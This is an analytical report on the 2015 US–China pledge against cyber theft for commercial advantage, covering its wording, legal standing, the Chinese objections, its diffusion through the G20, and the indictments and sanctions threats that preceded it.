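# The 2015 Obama–Xi cyber agreement as a precedent for AI accords

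## What did the United States and China agree in September 2015?

On 25 September 2015, during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Barack Obama announced that the two governments had reached a "common understanding" about hacking. Each promised not to conduct or knowingly support commercial cyber espionage, which means hacking to take trade secrets or other business information for companies to use. This promise, called the 2015 pledge in this report, came with arrangements for police cooperation and regular ministerial talks. It did not cover national-security espionage, the spying that governments do to inform their own diplomatic, military and security decisions. The same two governments would have to sign any serious accord on artificial intelligence, so the pledge is an obvious case to study first.

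American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing American companies' files. In 2011 the government's top counterintelligence office told Congress that Chinese actors were the world's "most active and persistent perpetrators of economic espionage", according to Dark Reading's *Feds Cite Chinese Cyber Army Capability*. The next year Keith Alexander, the general who ran the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying service, spoke of the greatest transfer of wealth in history. He put American companies' losses from intellectual property theft at about $250 billion a year, according to the International Business Times. That figure is weak because it came from Symantec, which sells security software, and covered theft by everyone, not only by China. As Segal pointed out in *The Scope of the Problem*, the counterintelligence office had itself warned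 in its 2011 report that academic estimates, running from $2 billion to $400 billion or more a year, "range so widely as to be meaningless". Washington was sure that the theft was large but had no usable figure for it, so it could never show in dollars how much a promise to stop it had saved.

### What the White House published

The cyber agreement takes up four bullet points in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit, between an item on military relations and one on law enforcement.

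In the agreement's first point, each government agrees to respond promptly when the other asks for information or assistance concerning malicious cyber activity. Each will cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and reduce hostile activity coming from its own territory, and will report back on the results "as appropriate". The cooperation only has to be "consistent with their respective national laws", and Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, wrote in Lawfare the day after the announcement that this gave both sides, China especially, an easy way out. Bruce McConnell of the EastWest Institute, a think tank, was more hopeful. Neither side had previously had much success in getting help from the other, and in *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* he saw this clause as the agreement's first step towards dealing with compliance.

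Each country pledged that its government would neither carry out nor knowingly support "cyber-enabled theft" of intellectual property, a term that here takes in trade secrets and "other confidential business information". The pledge covers only theft done "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The point on norms (rules of good conduct between states) is much softer. Both sides promise to work on norms for cyberspace and to set up a senior experts group to discuss them. They also "welcome" a July 2015 report by a United Nations group of government experts. According to the Observer Research Foundation's summary, that report affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace and accepted some peacetime rules: states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure or obstruct each other's computer emergency teams, and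 they should help with cybercrime investigations. In diplomatic language, McConnell places "welcome" above "note" and a long way below "endorse".

Finally, the two countries agreed to set up a ministerial meeting on cybercrime, which became known as the High-Level Joint Dialogue. The US Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General would co-chair it, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies would take part. China would name a lead official of ministerial rank and bring its Ministry of Public Security (the police), its Ministry of State Security (MSS, the civilian intelligence service), its justice ministry and its internet regulator. The two sides agreed to meet before the end of 2015 and twice a year after that, and to set up a hotline for urgent disputes. The dialogue replaced an earlier working group, which China had suspended in 2014 after the United States charged five Chinese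 officers with hacking.

This clause tasks the dialogue with reviewing "the timeliness and quality of responses" to requests for help, but not with judging whether either government has kept the pledge. It also leaves the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, off the list of participants, although the five officers belonged to it and its units had done much of the commercial hacking exposed by then. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a note for the US Congress, reports that some observers worried the agreement might not reflect the PLA's intentions.

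### What China published

The presidents issued no joint statement on cyber matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015), the two countries had avoided general joint statements since 2011. They instead negotiated identical bullet points on cyber security, which each side published separately. Item 48 of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) matches the American text almost word for word, including the pledge. Washington listed the passage under bilateral relations, while Beijing listed it under "Global Challenges", next to climate change and the ivory trade.

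For two days it was unclear whether China had agreed to the American wording. In the official transcript, the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi promised through an interpreter that neither government would "engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual properties", but he did not mention companies or competitive advantage. China had long denied stealing trade secrets and said it opposed the practice, so Goldsmith at first suspected that Xi was only repeating the old position. Then Adam Segal, the analyst who had questioned the loss estimates, pointed out the Chinese list. Goldsmith (2015) accepted in *Correction/Update* that China had taken on "the precise American formulation", though not in any binding document.

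The Chinese-language sentence, which China Daily's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) prints beside the English, is also close. "Knowingly support" becomes "support with knowledge of the situation" (在知情情况下支持). In the Chinese, the advantage must go to "their companies" (其企业), while the English says only "companies". Read literally, the English version would cover theft for a third country's firm, and the Chinese version might not. The difference probably matters little in practice.

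The White House's *FACT SHEET* on economic relations, a second American document from the visit, matters more. It records both countries affirming that states "should not conduct or knowingly support misappropriation of intellectual property" to give their companies an advantage. That wording covers bribing an engineer or photocopying a blueprint as well as hacking. But it only sets out what states in general should not do, whereas the cyber pledge is a commitment by these two governments about their own conduct. China's list includes the same affirmation at item 11, along with a commitment by both countries not to make foreign firms hand over technology as a general condition of doing business.

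### The four tests in the pledge

A theft breaks the pledge only if it meets all four conditions: a government committed or knowingly supported it, the thief used cyber means, the thief took intellectual property or confidential business information, and the purpose was to give companies a competitive advantage. A theft that fails any of these conditions may still be a crime, but it does not break the pledge.

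The pledge applies to governments, and the PLA and the MSS are plainly parts of the Chinese state. Contractor hackers, private people or firms paid by an agency to break into networks, are covered only if the state knowingly supports the theft, and nobody defined support. Goldsmith asked whether it includes officials who know about a theft and tolerate it. Xi told Obama that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people on Chinese soil. Obama accepted this, but said Xi could show that the state did not sponsor such hacking and would act against private hackers when it learned of them. The pledge includes only the part about sponsorship, so action against private hackers depends on the vaguer clause about mutual help.

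Anyone who alleges a breach therefore has to establish who carried out an intrusion and for whom, a problem known as attribution. Tracing an attack to a computer in Shanghai is not enough. An expert quoted by the Associated Press (2015) warned that the Chinese government could use intermediaries who would be very difficult to identify. McConnell wrote that if the attacks continued, the United States would have to present evidence of the Chinese government's involvement before it could claim a violation. It might prefer not to, because publishing the proof could compromise sensitive intelligence, as *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, a law firm's commentary, notes (Kohne, Kho and Turetsky, 2015).

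The pledge covers only theft by cyber means, so recruiting an employee to carry files out of the building falls under the softer economic affirmation instead.

The term "confidential business information" is broad enough to include a company's internal emails as well as its designs, but it does not obviously include everything a company holds. In *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement* (2015), David Mussington of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, asked whether the pledge protects the operating data of a power plant or other critical infrastructure, or whether that data is a fair target for foreign intelligence. He found no answer in the agreement. Government personnel files are more clearly outside the pledge. Hackers had recently taken a great many of them from the US Office of Personnel Management,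 and a Council on Foreign Relations review of the year treated that theft as apparently legitimate political and military espionage. James Clapper, the US intelligence chief, said he "kind of salutes them" for it.

Intent is the hardest condition to prove, because a stolen file looks the same whatever its intended use. If hackers copy the design of a turbine blade that could be used in a fighter jet or an airliner, the theft is national-security espionage if the air force requested it, but the pledge forbids it if a state-owned aircraft maker gets the design. In a country where the state owns both, the file may well go to both. Goldsmith saw that China could steal commercial secrets and cite national or economic security as the reason. The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) goes further and argues that the pledge concerns only the end-user of the intelligence, even though both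 presidents kept talking about the act of collecting it. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm Against Commercial* (Burke, 2021) observes that neither president elaborated on where hacking for security stops and hacking for commerce begins.

Testimony from the following March shows how these conditions work together. The head of the NSA, Michael Rogers, told a congressional committee that operations from China were still targeting and exploiting American networks, including private ones. Goldsmith (2016), in *China and Cybertheft*, could not say whether this broke the pledge, because Rogers had not told the public whether the Chinese government ran or knowingly supported the intrusions, or whether they were meant to help Chinese firms. Goldsmith's description of the pledge as "both narrow and vague" seems right. It was narrow largely by design, since Washington wanted to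 keep spying for its own security, and it may have had to be vague for the two governments to agree on any text.

### Its legal standing, and what it left out

The 2015 pledge is a political commitment, not a treaty, and no court or international body can enforce it. Jeffrey Vagle, a law lecturer at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "a gentleman's agreement" in Knowledge at Wharton. International law also contained no serious restrictions on espionage and did not distinguish economic from traditional espionage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*.

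The published texts contain no definitions, penalties or end date. They also have no procedure for leaving, so either government could stop observing the pledge without ever renouncing it. The texts provide no way, such as inspections, for one party to verify that the other is keeping its word. Mussington thought the lack of verification was a missed chance for both sides, since agreed facts and a set way of discussing disputes might have kept one remaining intrusion from damaging the whole relationship.

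The agreement had no enforcement mechanism, but it left the United States free to use its own laws against hackers. In May 2014 the Justice Department had indicted, or formally charged, the five PLA officers for hacking six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. The officers were unlikely ever to appear in an American court, so the charges served mainly to attribute the hacking publicly to named people. The United States could also impose sanctions under an executive order of April 2015. The order let the Treasury freeze the American property of anyone responsible for or complicit in certain cyber activities, including large thefts of trade secrets for commercial advantage, and it barred such people from entering the country. Rollins and colleagues report that the government had not used the order against anyone as of mid-October 2015. Both indictments and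 sanctions remained available after the deal. Obama said that the United States would apply its tools "either retrospectively or prospectively", so Chinese companies that had already profited from stolen secrets got no amnesty.

China admitted nothing, and The Cipher Brief reported that some analysts thought it therefore gave up little by making the promise. The agreement also did nothing about past losses and did not cover thieves who work without state support. Robert Cattanach, a former Justice Department lawyer, asked the Associated Press whether it would affect China's probing of the American power grid, financial sector and health industry. Based on its wording, it mostly would not, because the pledge concerns theft to benefit companies, and the only protection for infrastructure is in the UN report that the two sides had merely welcomed.

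China did concede that stealing secrets for companies is different from other spying, and wrong. No Chinese leader had accepted that principle before. Two months later, in November 2015, the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, adopted nearly the same sentence at their summit in Antalya, as Burke recounts. They kept the words about intent and competitive advantage, and also left them undefined.

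## Why does the pledge forbid theft for companies but not spying for the state?

The 2015 pledge copies a rule that the United States already applied to its own spies. American agencies take foreign secrets on a huge scale, including those of foreign companies, but say they do not take them for American companies to use. The United States wanted China to accept the same limit. Chinese officials had long argued, with some justification, that the limit suited the country that invented it.

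### The American rule

*The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms*, by the law professor Samuel Rascoff, traces the rule against spying for companies to the Nixon years, when Japanese carmakers were beginning to threaten American ones. A presidential advisory board on intelligence debated whether spies should help American companies compete and decided they should not. Its head later spoke of "obvious conflicts of interest". Jimmy Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, reopened the question but gave up when his senior staff objected. The idea returned after the Cold War, when the agencies needed a new purpose, and the CIA directors of George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton rejected it. An officer overseas told one of them, Robert Gates, "I'm prepared to give my life for my country, but not for a company," and Gates repeated the remark to business leaders in Detroit.

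For about forty years this was only a policy. It first appeared in a public document with legal force in January 2014, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked secret files about American surveillance. The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), known as PPD-28, covers the interception of communications. It lets agencies collect foreign trade secrets "only to protect the national security" of the United States and its partners and allies, not to give American companies a competitive advantage. A footnote adds that "identifying trade or sanctions violations or government influence or direction" does not count as competitive advantage.

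Goldsmith (2015), in *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage*, reads the official statements as allowing American agencies to steal a foreign firm's trade secrets, so long as they do not do it on behalf of an American firm or give the secrets to one. James Woolsey, a CIA director under Clinton, gave three main reasons for targeting foreign companies: to see how sanctions are working, to catch bribery, and to track dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses. Officials told the New York Times that the NSA cannot spy on Airbus and give the results to Boeing. But it can spy on European or Asian trade negotiators and pass what it learns to American trade officials, which benefits American firms as a group. Goldsmith cites a 1996 report in which the NSA put the benefit to American industry at tens of billions of dollars over several years.

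### Why Washington drew the line there

American officials take it for granted that every state spies for its own security. They see spying for companies differently because companies in a market economy are private and compete with each other. George Tenet, another CIA director, asked in testimony whom the agency would help: "Corporate giants? The little guy? All of them?" Any choice would be unfair to somebody. Rascoff doubts that this explains much, since Boeing has no serious American rival and nobody at home would lose if the CIA helped it. He puts more weight on the culture of the CIA, whose officers thought business beneath them, and perhaps on its leaders' wish to keep companies from capturing the agency.

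There is also an economic argument. A company has less reason to keep spending heavily on research after a rival gets the results for free. Future of Privacy Forum's *Peter Swire on Economic Espionage* defends the American position on the grounds that protecting trade secrets encourages investment, and some evidence now supports this. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms from 1995 to 2024 and tracked the firms afterwards. Revenue and research spending both fell by roughly 40% within five years. Firms that spies targeted unsuccessfully showed no such fall, which suggests that the theft caused the damage. The study covers espionage in general, and only cases that became public, so its figure does not estimate the cost of Chinese hacking.

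This is a good argument against stealing trade secrets, but a weaker one for forbidding the theft only when it is done to help companies. A company whose designs are stolen for a foreign defence ministry may be hurt just as badly if the ministry's suppliers later compete with it.

Goldsmith argues more bluntly that the rule serves American interests. The United States has more valuable commercial secrets than any other country and the most powerful electronic spies, so the rule that suits it best bans commercial theft but allows spying for the state. Rascoff objects that the United States kept the rule even when dropping it would have been useful, such as during the rise of Japanese industry. Both accounts seem partly right. Habit may explain why American agencies followed the rule for so long, while self-interest explains why Washington worked so hard to get other countries to adopt it.

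### The Chinese objection

The Chinese state owns many of the country's largest companies, and its leaders treat catching up with richer countries as a matter of national survival. At a panel described in Asia Society's *Creating Norms in Cybersecurity*, James Lewis, an American specialist on cyber policy, said that for China, building national champions (large firms that the state backs to lead an industry) is part of building the nation, so it bears on national security. On that view, a rule that allows spying for the state but forbids spying for firms favors the United States, because it allows everything an American agency would want to do and forbids much of what a Chinese one would.

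Goldsmith (2013) notes in *Reflections on U.S. Economic Espionage, Post-Snowden* that the United States generally took foreign intellectual property, or declined to protect it, when it was less developed, and he thinks it "makes perfect sense" that China would do likewise. *The New Industrial Espionage* (2014), by the former US counterintelligence chief Joel Brenner in The American Interest, gives the best-known example, Francis Cabot Lowell's 1812 trip to Britain, where he memorised the workings of the Cartwright loom.

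Snowden's files made the objection much easier to argue. They indicated that the NSA had spied on Petrobras, the Brazilian state oil company, on China Telecom, and on Pacnet, a Hong Kong operator of undersea cables. The agency had also broken into Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014) quotes an NSA document that gives a reason: "Many of our targets communicate over Huawei-produced products." The agency wanted to know how to exploit that equipment wherever it was installed.

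Xi raised the reports with Obama at a summit in The Hague in March 2014. According to a news report republished by Transcend (2014), Obama told him that the United States did not spy for commercial advantage, and the White House aide Ben Rhodes told reporters, "We don't share information with our companies." Two months later the Justice Department charged the five PLA officers. The Chinese defence ministry replied that the Snowden case had long since exposed American "hypocrisy and double standards" (WGBH, *In China, Anger at U.S. Hacking Charges and Claims of Hypocrisy*, 2014). Within days China published a long list of its own accusations, *The United States' Global Surveillance Record* (Beijing Review, 2014), which names Huawei, the commerce ministry, banks, telecoms companies and universities among the NSA's targets.

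*The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle* (Goldsmith, 2014) answers the charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that a hypocrite professes a principle and breaks it. If the NSA steals from Huawei but gives nothing to Huawei's American competitors, it has kept to the principle it professes. However, according to Statewatch's *The US Government's Secret Plans to Spy for American Corporations*, a leaked secret 2009 planning review from the office of the US intelligence chief raised the possibility of spying to help American companies, which is closer to what Washington denies doing. The review doesn't show that such spying took place, but it does suggest that the taboo was less absolute than officials claimed.

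The hypocrisy charge is therefore mostly unproven, but the charge of self-interest stands. Goldsmith wrote that he had never heard a good American answer to it. Rascoff notes that nobody outside the US government can check whether its agencies obey their rule. So Beijing had to take American restraint on trust, although Washington was not willing to take Chinese denials that way.

### What international law says

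International law has no serious rule against espionage, so neither side could appeal to it against the other. But most hacking from abroad breaks the law of the victim's country, whether the hackers are after jet engine designs or a diplomat's email. Goldsmith observes that this applies to American operations abroad as much as to Chinese ones. When the United States charges people only for commercial hacking, it is choosing which breaches of its own law to punish.

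Brenner thinks trade law supplies the missing rule. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, refers to "unfair commercial use" of secrets, so he argues that the distinction is not a self-serving American one. Goldsmith has found such arguments weak, and he is probably right. TRIPS obliges each member to protect trade secrets in its own legal system, which falls well short of a rule about what a member's spies may do in another country.

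The United States had not proposed its rule against stealing trade secrets to benefit companies to the UN group of experts whose July 2015 report Washington and Beijing later welcomed. Gary Brown and Christopher Yung of Marine Corps University, in The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1*, suspect that Washington expected China and Russia to block the rule.

### What Beijing conceded

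Before September 2015, China denied the thefts. According to Brown and Yung, it also did not seem to accept that economic espionage was a separate kind of spying, on the grounds that anything that strengthened the Chinese economy ultimately served national security. Once Xi had agreed that theft to give companies an advantage was off limits, his officials could no longer argue that helping a company was a security purpose in itself. They also could not answer a proven case simply by pointing to Snowden, because China had made its own promise.

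China kept up its denials, however. In February 2020 the United States charged four members of the Chinese military with breaking into Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. China Daily (2020) reported a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the Chinese government and military had never engaged in cyber theft of trade secrets. He did not defend such theft as legitimate, so China had not withdrawn its 2015 concession, at least in its rhetoric.

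Washington made no comparable concession, since it was promising to do what it said it already did. The pledge also left both sides free to continue their ordinary spying. Four days after the announcement, James Clapper, the U.S. director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that he did not believe the two countries had agreed "to stop spying on each other".

### Four thefts, and who ends up with the file

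Suppose a Chinese agency hacks into an American network and takes government personnel records, the design of a fighter jet, navigation software, or a manufacturer's pricing strategy. In each case a state has used cyber means, so whether the pledge forbids the theft depends on the type of information and the purpose of taking it. For every item except the personnel records, the answer depends on who ends up using the information.

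The theft from the Office of Personnel Management is a real case of national-security espionage. Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* reports that the hackers took data on some 22 million people, and senators said they also took five million sets of fingerprints. These files are neither intellectual property nor business information, and a company would have little use for them, but they could help a foreign service identify American spies.

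American officials described the theft of records from their own Office of Personnel Management (OPM) as the kind of spying they would do themselves. Clapper called it "a passive intelligence collection activity just like we do" (*Intel chiefs draw distinction between digital espionage and malicious hacks*, The Christian Science Monitor). Given the same opportunity, he said, "I don't think we'd hesitate for a minute" (*U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach*, Federal News Network). Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, told an interviewer that he "would not have thought twice" about taking the equivalent Chinese records (Wittes, 2015, *Michael Hayden*).

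When Clapper reminded the senators of the saying about people who live in glass houses, the committee's chairman, John McCain, answered, "That is astounding." His irritation is easy to understand, because the loss of those files probably did the United States more harm than the loss of most trade secrets. But the pledge sorts thefts by purpose, regardless of the damage they do.

**Fighter-jet designs.** At the same hearing, Senator Joe Manchin said that China's J-31 fighter was "pretty much mirroring" the American F-35. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, confirmed that China had stolen information from defence contractors and that this had helped it develop weapons. A jet's design is intellectual property. The theft looks like national-security espionage if its purpose is to arm the Chinese air force, but a Chinese company builds the plane and profits from it, as Brown and Yung say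 of stolen weapons technology in general.

Clapper told the senators that the pledge covered theft to benefit Chinese commercial firms "or their defense industries". The published text does not mention defence industries, though a state-owned arms maker is still a company. His reading would forbid nearly all theft of weapons designs, which is stricter than the rule the United States applies to itself. According to a 1994 intelligence journal article cited by Rascoff, American defence contractors may receive government intelligence when they need it for a project such as a new weapon. It seems more natural to read the pledge as forbidding only theft for civil products, though export sales of the fighter would then be a borderline case.

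Some navigation software can steer either a missile or a cargo ship. If China steals the code for a military laboratory that wants to build or defeat missiles, the United States has little ground to object, because Woolsey listed dual-use technology among the things American spies look for in foreign companies. If a Chinese shipping-equipment firm puts the stolen code in its products, the theft is the kind the pledge forbids.

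Stolen technology may take a long route from spy to company. Stewart Baker (2025), in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?*, describes a system in which it goes to some two dozen Chinese universities, which patent it, and the patents then pass to companies. The pledge is worded in terms of the thief's intent, so code taken for the navy and handed to a company two years later arguably does not violate it, if the navy really was the reason for the theft. Outsiders cannot see that intent, and in practice they have to judge it from whose product the code turns up in, which they can see only sometimes.

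China could classify such a theft as security work without lying. Burke suggests that its leaders may sincerely see dual-use technology as a security matter. He adds that the United States made this easier under Donald Trump, when it began to treat economic security and national security as much the same thing.

Theft of a pricing strategy is the easiest breach to recognise. A manufacturer's price plans are confidential business information, they have no obvious military use, and a competitor can profit from them immediately. Senator Jeff Sessions described a company in an allied country that had bid for a contract after the Chinese had obtained all its bid data. Rogers, the head of the NSA, agreed that this kind of thing had been happening.

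Yet even here, it matters who ends up using the file. China's commerce ministry might use it to prepare for trade talks without any company ever seeing it. Goldsmith argues that American policy would let the NSA spy on Airbus for that purpose. He also noticed that parts of the 2014 indictment appeared to target Chinese spying connected with trade negotiations. If so, the Justice Department was charging people with something that American policy allows.

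### How the rule spread, and where it stands

Other governments soon asked China for the same promise. Britain got it in October 2015, during Xi's visit to London. Germany's position is less clear. Segal mentions a report that Berlin would sign a deal in 2016, Rascoff already counts Germany among the countries with an agreement, and Baker writes only "possibly Germany". Australia and Canada announced similar understandings with Beijing in April and June 2017.

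The pledge's widest endorsement came from the G20 at Antalya. Russia signed up, as did Brazil, whose oil company the NSA had spied on. Under the G20 text, no country "should conduct or support" theft for companies. The text omits the word "knowingly", which on paper makes it stricter on governments that ignore theft by their contractors, but "should" is weaker than the "will" in the American and Chinese text. Burke doubts that the G20 would have agreed to so substantial a rule if Washington had not settled with Beijing first. By some estimates, China was behind more than half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage, so a rule that left China out would have meant little.

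By 2025 the norm was weak. Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, thinks it was "already dead" by 2022 and notes that neither China nor the G20 has renewed the promises of 2015. He also says it was never really international. France and Israel regularly face accusations of spying for their companies, and British law treats the country's economic well-being as a legitimate purpose of intelligence work. The United States, however, kept its own rule. Joe Biden's executive order (White House, 2022) repeats PPD-28's ban on collecting trade secrets for American companies in nearly the same words, though Biden partly revoked PPD-28 the same day.

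Baker proposes that American agencies cautiously begin passing stolen commercial secrets to companies in industries that China has targeted. Defence contractors and makers of dual-use technology would probably receive them first. Beijing, meanwhile, has returned to the argument it made before 2015. When the United States charged twelve Chinese nationals with hacking in March 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals* (2025) accused American intelligence of attacking Chinese high-tech companies and told Washington to "ditch its double standards".

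## Did indictments and the threat of sanctions bring China to sign?

The threat of sanctions probably did bring China to sign, at least by determining the timing. At the end of August 2015, American newspapers reported that the White House was preparing to punish Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Ten days later, Xi's special envoy was in Washington negotiating what became the 2015 pledge. The May 2014 indictment of the five PLA officers is harder to credit, because China first responded by breaking off its existing cyber talks with the United States. China also had its own reasons to think it could make the promise without giving up much, and nobody outside its leadership knows how much each of these factors mattered.

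### From exposure to prosecution

Until about 2011, American officials could not say publicly that China was hacking companies for their secrets, because the government treated that as classified. John Carlin, who later ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, recalled this in the Federalist Society's *Book Review* (2019), a talk about his book.

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security firm, published a detailed report on a group of hackers it called APT1. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) announced evidence linking the group to Unit 61398 of the PLA and counted 141 victims since 2006. The firm traced the attacks to a 12-storey office building in Shanghai, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer security firm blames cyber spying on Chinese military* (2013). MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) explains that some of the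 hackers had carelessly logged in to their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts through the army's hacking infrastructure, which sits outside China's internet filter. Mandiant still had to infer who gave the orders, and it called the group "likely government-sponsored" in a passage that Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"* reproduces.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional". Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, called the findings "essentially correct". American officials could now discuss the hacking without revealing secret intelligence, and in May 2013 the Pentagon directly accused the Chinese military in its annual report to Congress.

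Obama meant to press the point when he met Xi in June 2013 at Sunnylands, an estate in California. Snowden's disclosures reached the press at the same time. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant, says the disclosures drew public attention to American spying and complicated any leverage Washington had. The two governments did begin formal negotiations on cyber issues that year, according to RAND, and Obama kept raising the subject with Xi, but he got no promise.

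The Justice Department meanwhile prepared criminal charges, as Carlin told Stewart Baker in The Cyberlaw Podcast's *Tomayto, Tomahto*. His division had no budget for the work, so it flew in a few prosecutors, put them in what was basically a supply closet, and asked them to search the intelligence files for a case. Some US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district, turned the case down before David Hickton in Pittsburgh agreed to take it. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their work would get harder because the hackers would learn from the charges. Other departments raised what Carlin called a "parade of horribles" about how China might respond.

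Companies were also reluctant to complain. One company's top lawyer told Carlin that the company expected about five more years of profit in China before the theft put it out of business, and would wait until then to complain.

On 19 May 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice announced 31 counts against five Chinese military officers, covering 2006 to 2014. At the press conference, the FBI's Robert Anderson explained the charges by saying that diplomacy and public exposure "have failed to curtail these activities" (Anderson (2014), in *Combating State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*). The department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes what prosecutors said the hackers took.

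| Victim | When | What the hackers allegedly took | The Chinese interest at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | 2008 | Thousands of emails and attachments | Alcoa had just announced a partnership with a state-owned firm |
| Westinghouse | 2010–11 | Specifications for pipes in its AP1000 nuclear plants; executives' emails | It was building four such plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned firm |
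| U.S. Steel | 2010 | Names and descriptions of its computers | It was fighting trade cases against Chinese steelmakers |
| Allegheny Technologies | 2012 | Login details for nearly every employee | It had both a joint venture and a trade dispute with a state-owned firm |
| United Steelworkers (a trade union) | 2012 | Senior staff's emails about strategy | It was campaigning against Chinese trade practices |
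| SolarWorld | 2012 | Thousands of files on costs, production and cash flow; its lawyers' advice | American officials had just found that Chinese solar makers were selling below fair value |

Much of the material allegedly stolen is correspondence and legal strategy, and only the Westinghouse pipe design is plainly engineering. Only two of the 31 counts charge economic espionage or the theft of trade secrets. The rest concern breaking into computers, planting malicious code and identity theft, which are easier to prove because prosecutors don't have to show who used the files.

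The indictment alleges one direct link between the unit and a company. Prosecutors said that from 2006 until at least 2009, Unit 61398 assigned Huang Zhenyu, one of the five indicted officers, to do programming for a state-owned company. The work included building a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries, including American companies. None of the officers has stood trial, so no court has tested these allegations.

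Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues on the day of the indictment. That ended the talks begun in 2013, so the indictment, sixteen months before the pledge, left the two governments with less contact on hacking than before.

### An arrest in Canada and a new sanctions order

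Critics called the indictment theatre because the officers would stay in China. Carlin responded by citing the case of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom Canadian police had arrested at America's request. The Justice Department charged him in August 2014 over the theft of data on the C-17 military transport and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. By Carlin's account, China immediately arrested two Canadians who owned a coffee shop and told Canada it would release them only if it got Su back. Canada refused and extradited him to the United States, where he pleaded guilty in March 2016.

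Carlin believes that Su's case influenced Beijing's thinking because it showed that people charged by the United States do get caught. That is plausible, but the case concerned warplanes, so it was much closer to national-security espionage than to the theft that the pledge forbids. It gave China a reason to worry about arrests, but no particular reason to renounce hacking to benefit companies.

The sanctions order of April 2015, Executive Order 13694, was a better fit. Carlin traces it to North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures. Officials choosing a response found that no existing order let them sanction anyone for hacking, so they had to use one written for North Korea's other offences. The Washington Post reported at the time that the new order had been in the works for two years, so the attack may have sped it up more than caused it.

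The Federal Register's *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015) cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as the main legal basis for the sanctions. The Act lets a president restrict foreigners' dealings with the United States after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury could freeze the assets of any foreign person or company it named and bar Americans from doing business with them, without a trial or a defendant in custody.

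Most importantly for China, the order covered the companies that received stolen secrets as well as the hackers who took them. American penalties have little effect on a PLA officer in Shanghai, who probably has no American bank account and no plans to visit the United States. But a large state-owned company may raise money in New York, buy American parts and send its executives to American trade fairs. For the first time, companies that gained from the theft risked losing that access.

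The order carried the date of 1 April and then sat unused. Baker took to calling it the "April Fools order".

### The four weeks before the pledge

In June 2015 American officials blamed China for the theft of the personnel records, and the White House began to threaten sanctions. The Post reported on 30 August that the White House was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015) added the next day that officials expected to target about five companies. Sanctions could cut those firms off from American financial markets and trade, and might stop their executives from travelling to the United States. The law firm Orrick's note *U.S. Considers Sanctions Against China For Cyber Hacking And Trade Secret Misappropriation* said the plan was not a reprisal for the theft of the personnel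 records. It was aimed at commercial theft, which kept it consistent with the American rule that spying on governments is acceptable.

Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing in late August. Glaser and Vitello (2016), in *Xi's First State Visit to US*, write that she apparently warned that the summit would suffer unless China acted on cybertheft, and that Xi agreed to send an envoy to find a solution. Wiseman and Dilanian (2015), in *US-China agreement on hackers marks progress on cybertheft issue*, report American officials as saying that China sent the delegation after the sanctions plan appeared in the press. The two accounts are compatible. Glaser and Vitello think someone timed the leak to force the issue before Xi arrived.

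The envoy was Meng Jianzhu, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo who oversaw China's police, courts and domestic security. He was in Washington from 9 to 12 September. The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015) records that he met the FBI director and had a "frank and open exchange" with Rice. His delegation also met officials from several departments, including the Treasury, which would have imposed the sanctions. China Daily (2015) lists the delegation as coming from the ministries of public security, state security, justice and information technology, with no mention of the PLA, whose officers the Americans had charged.

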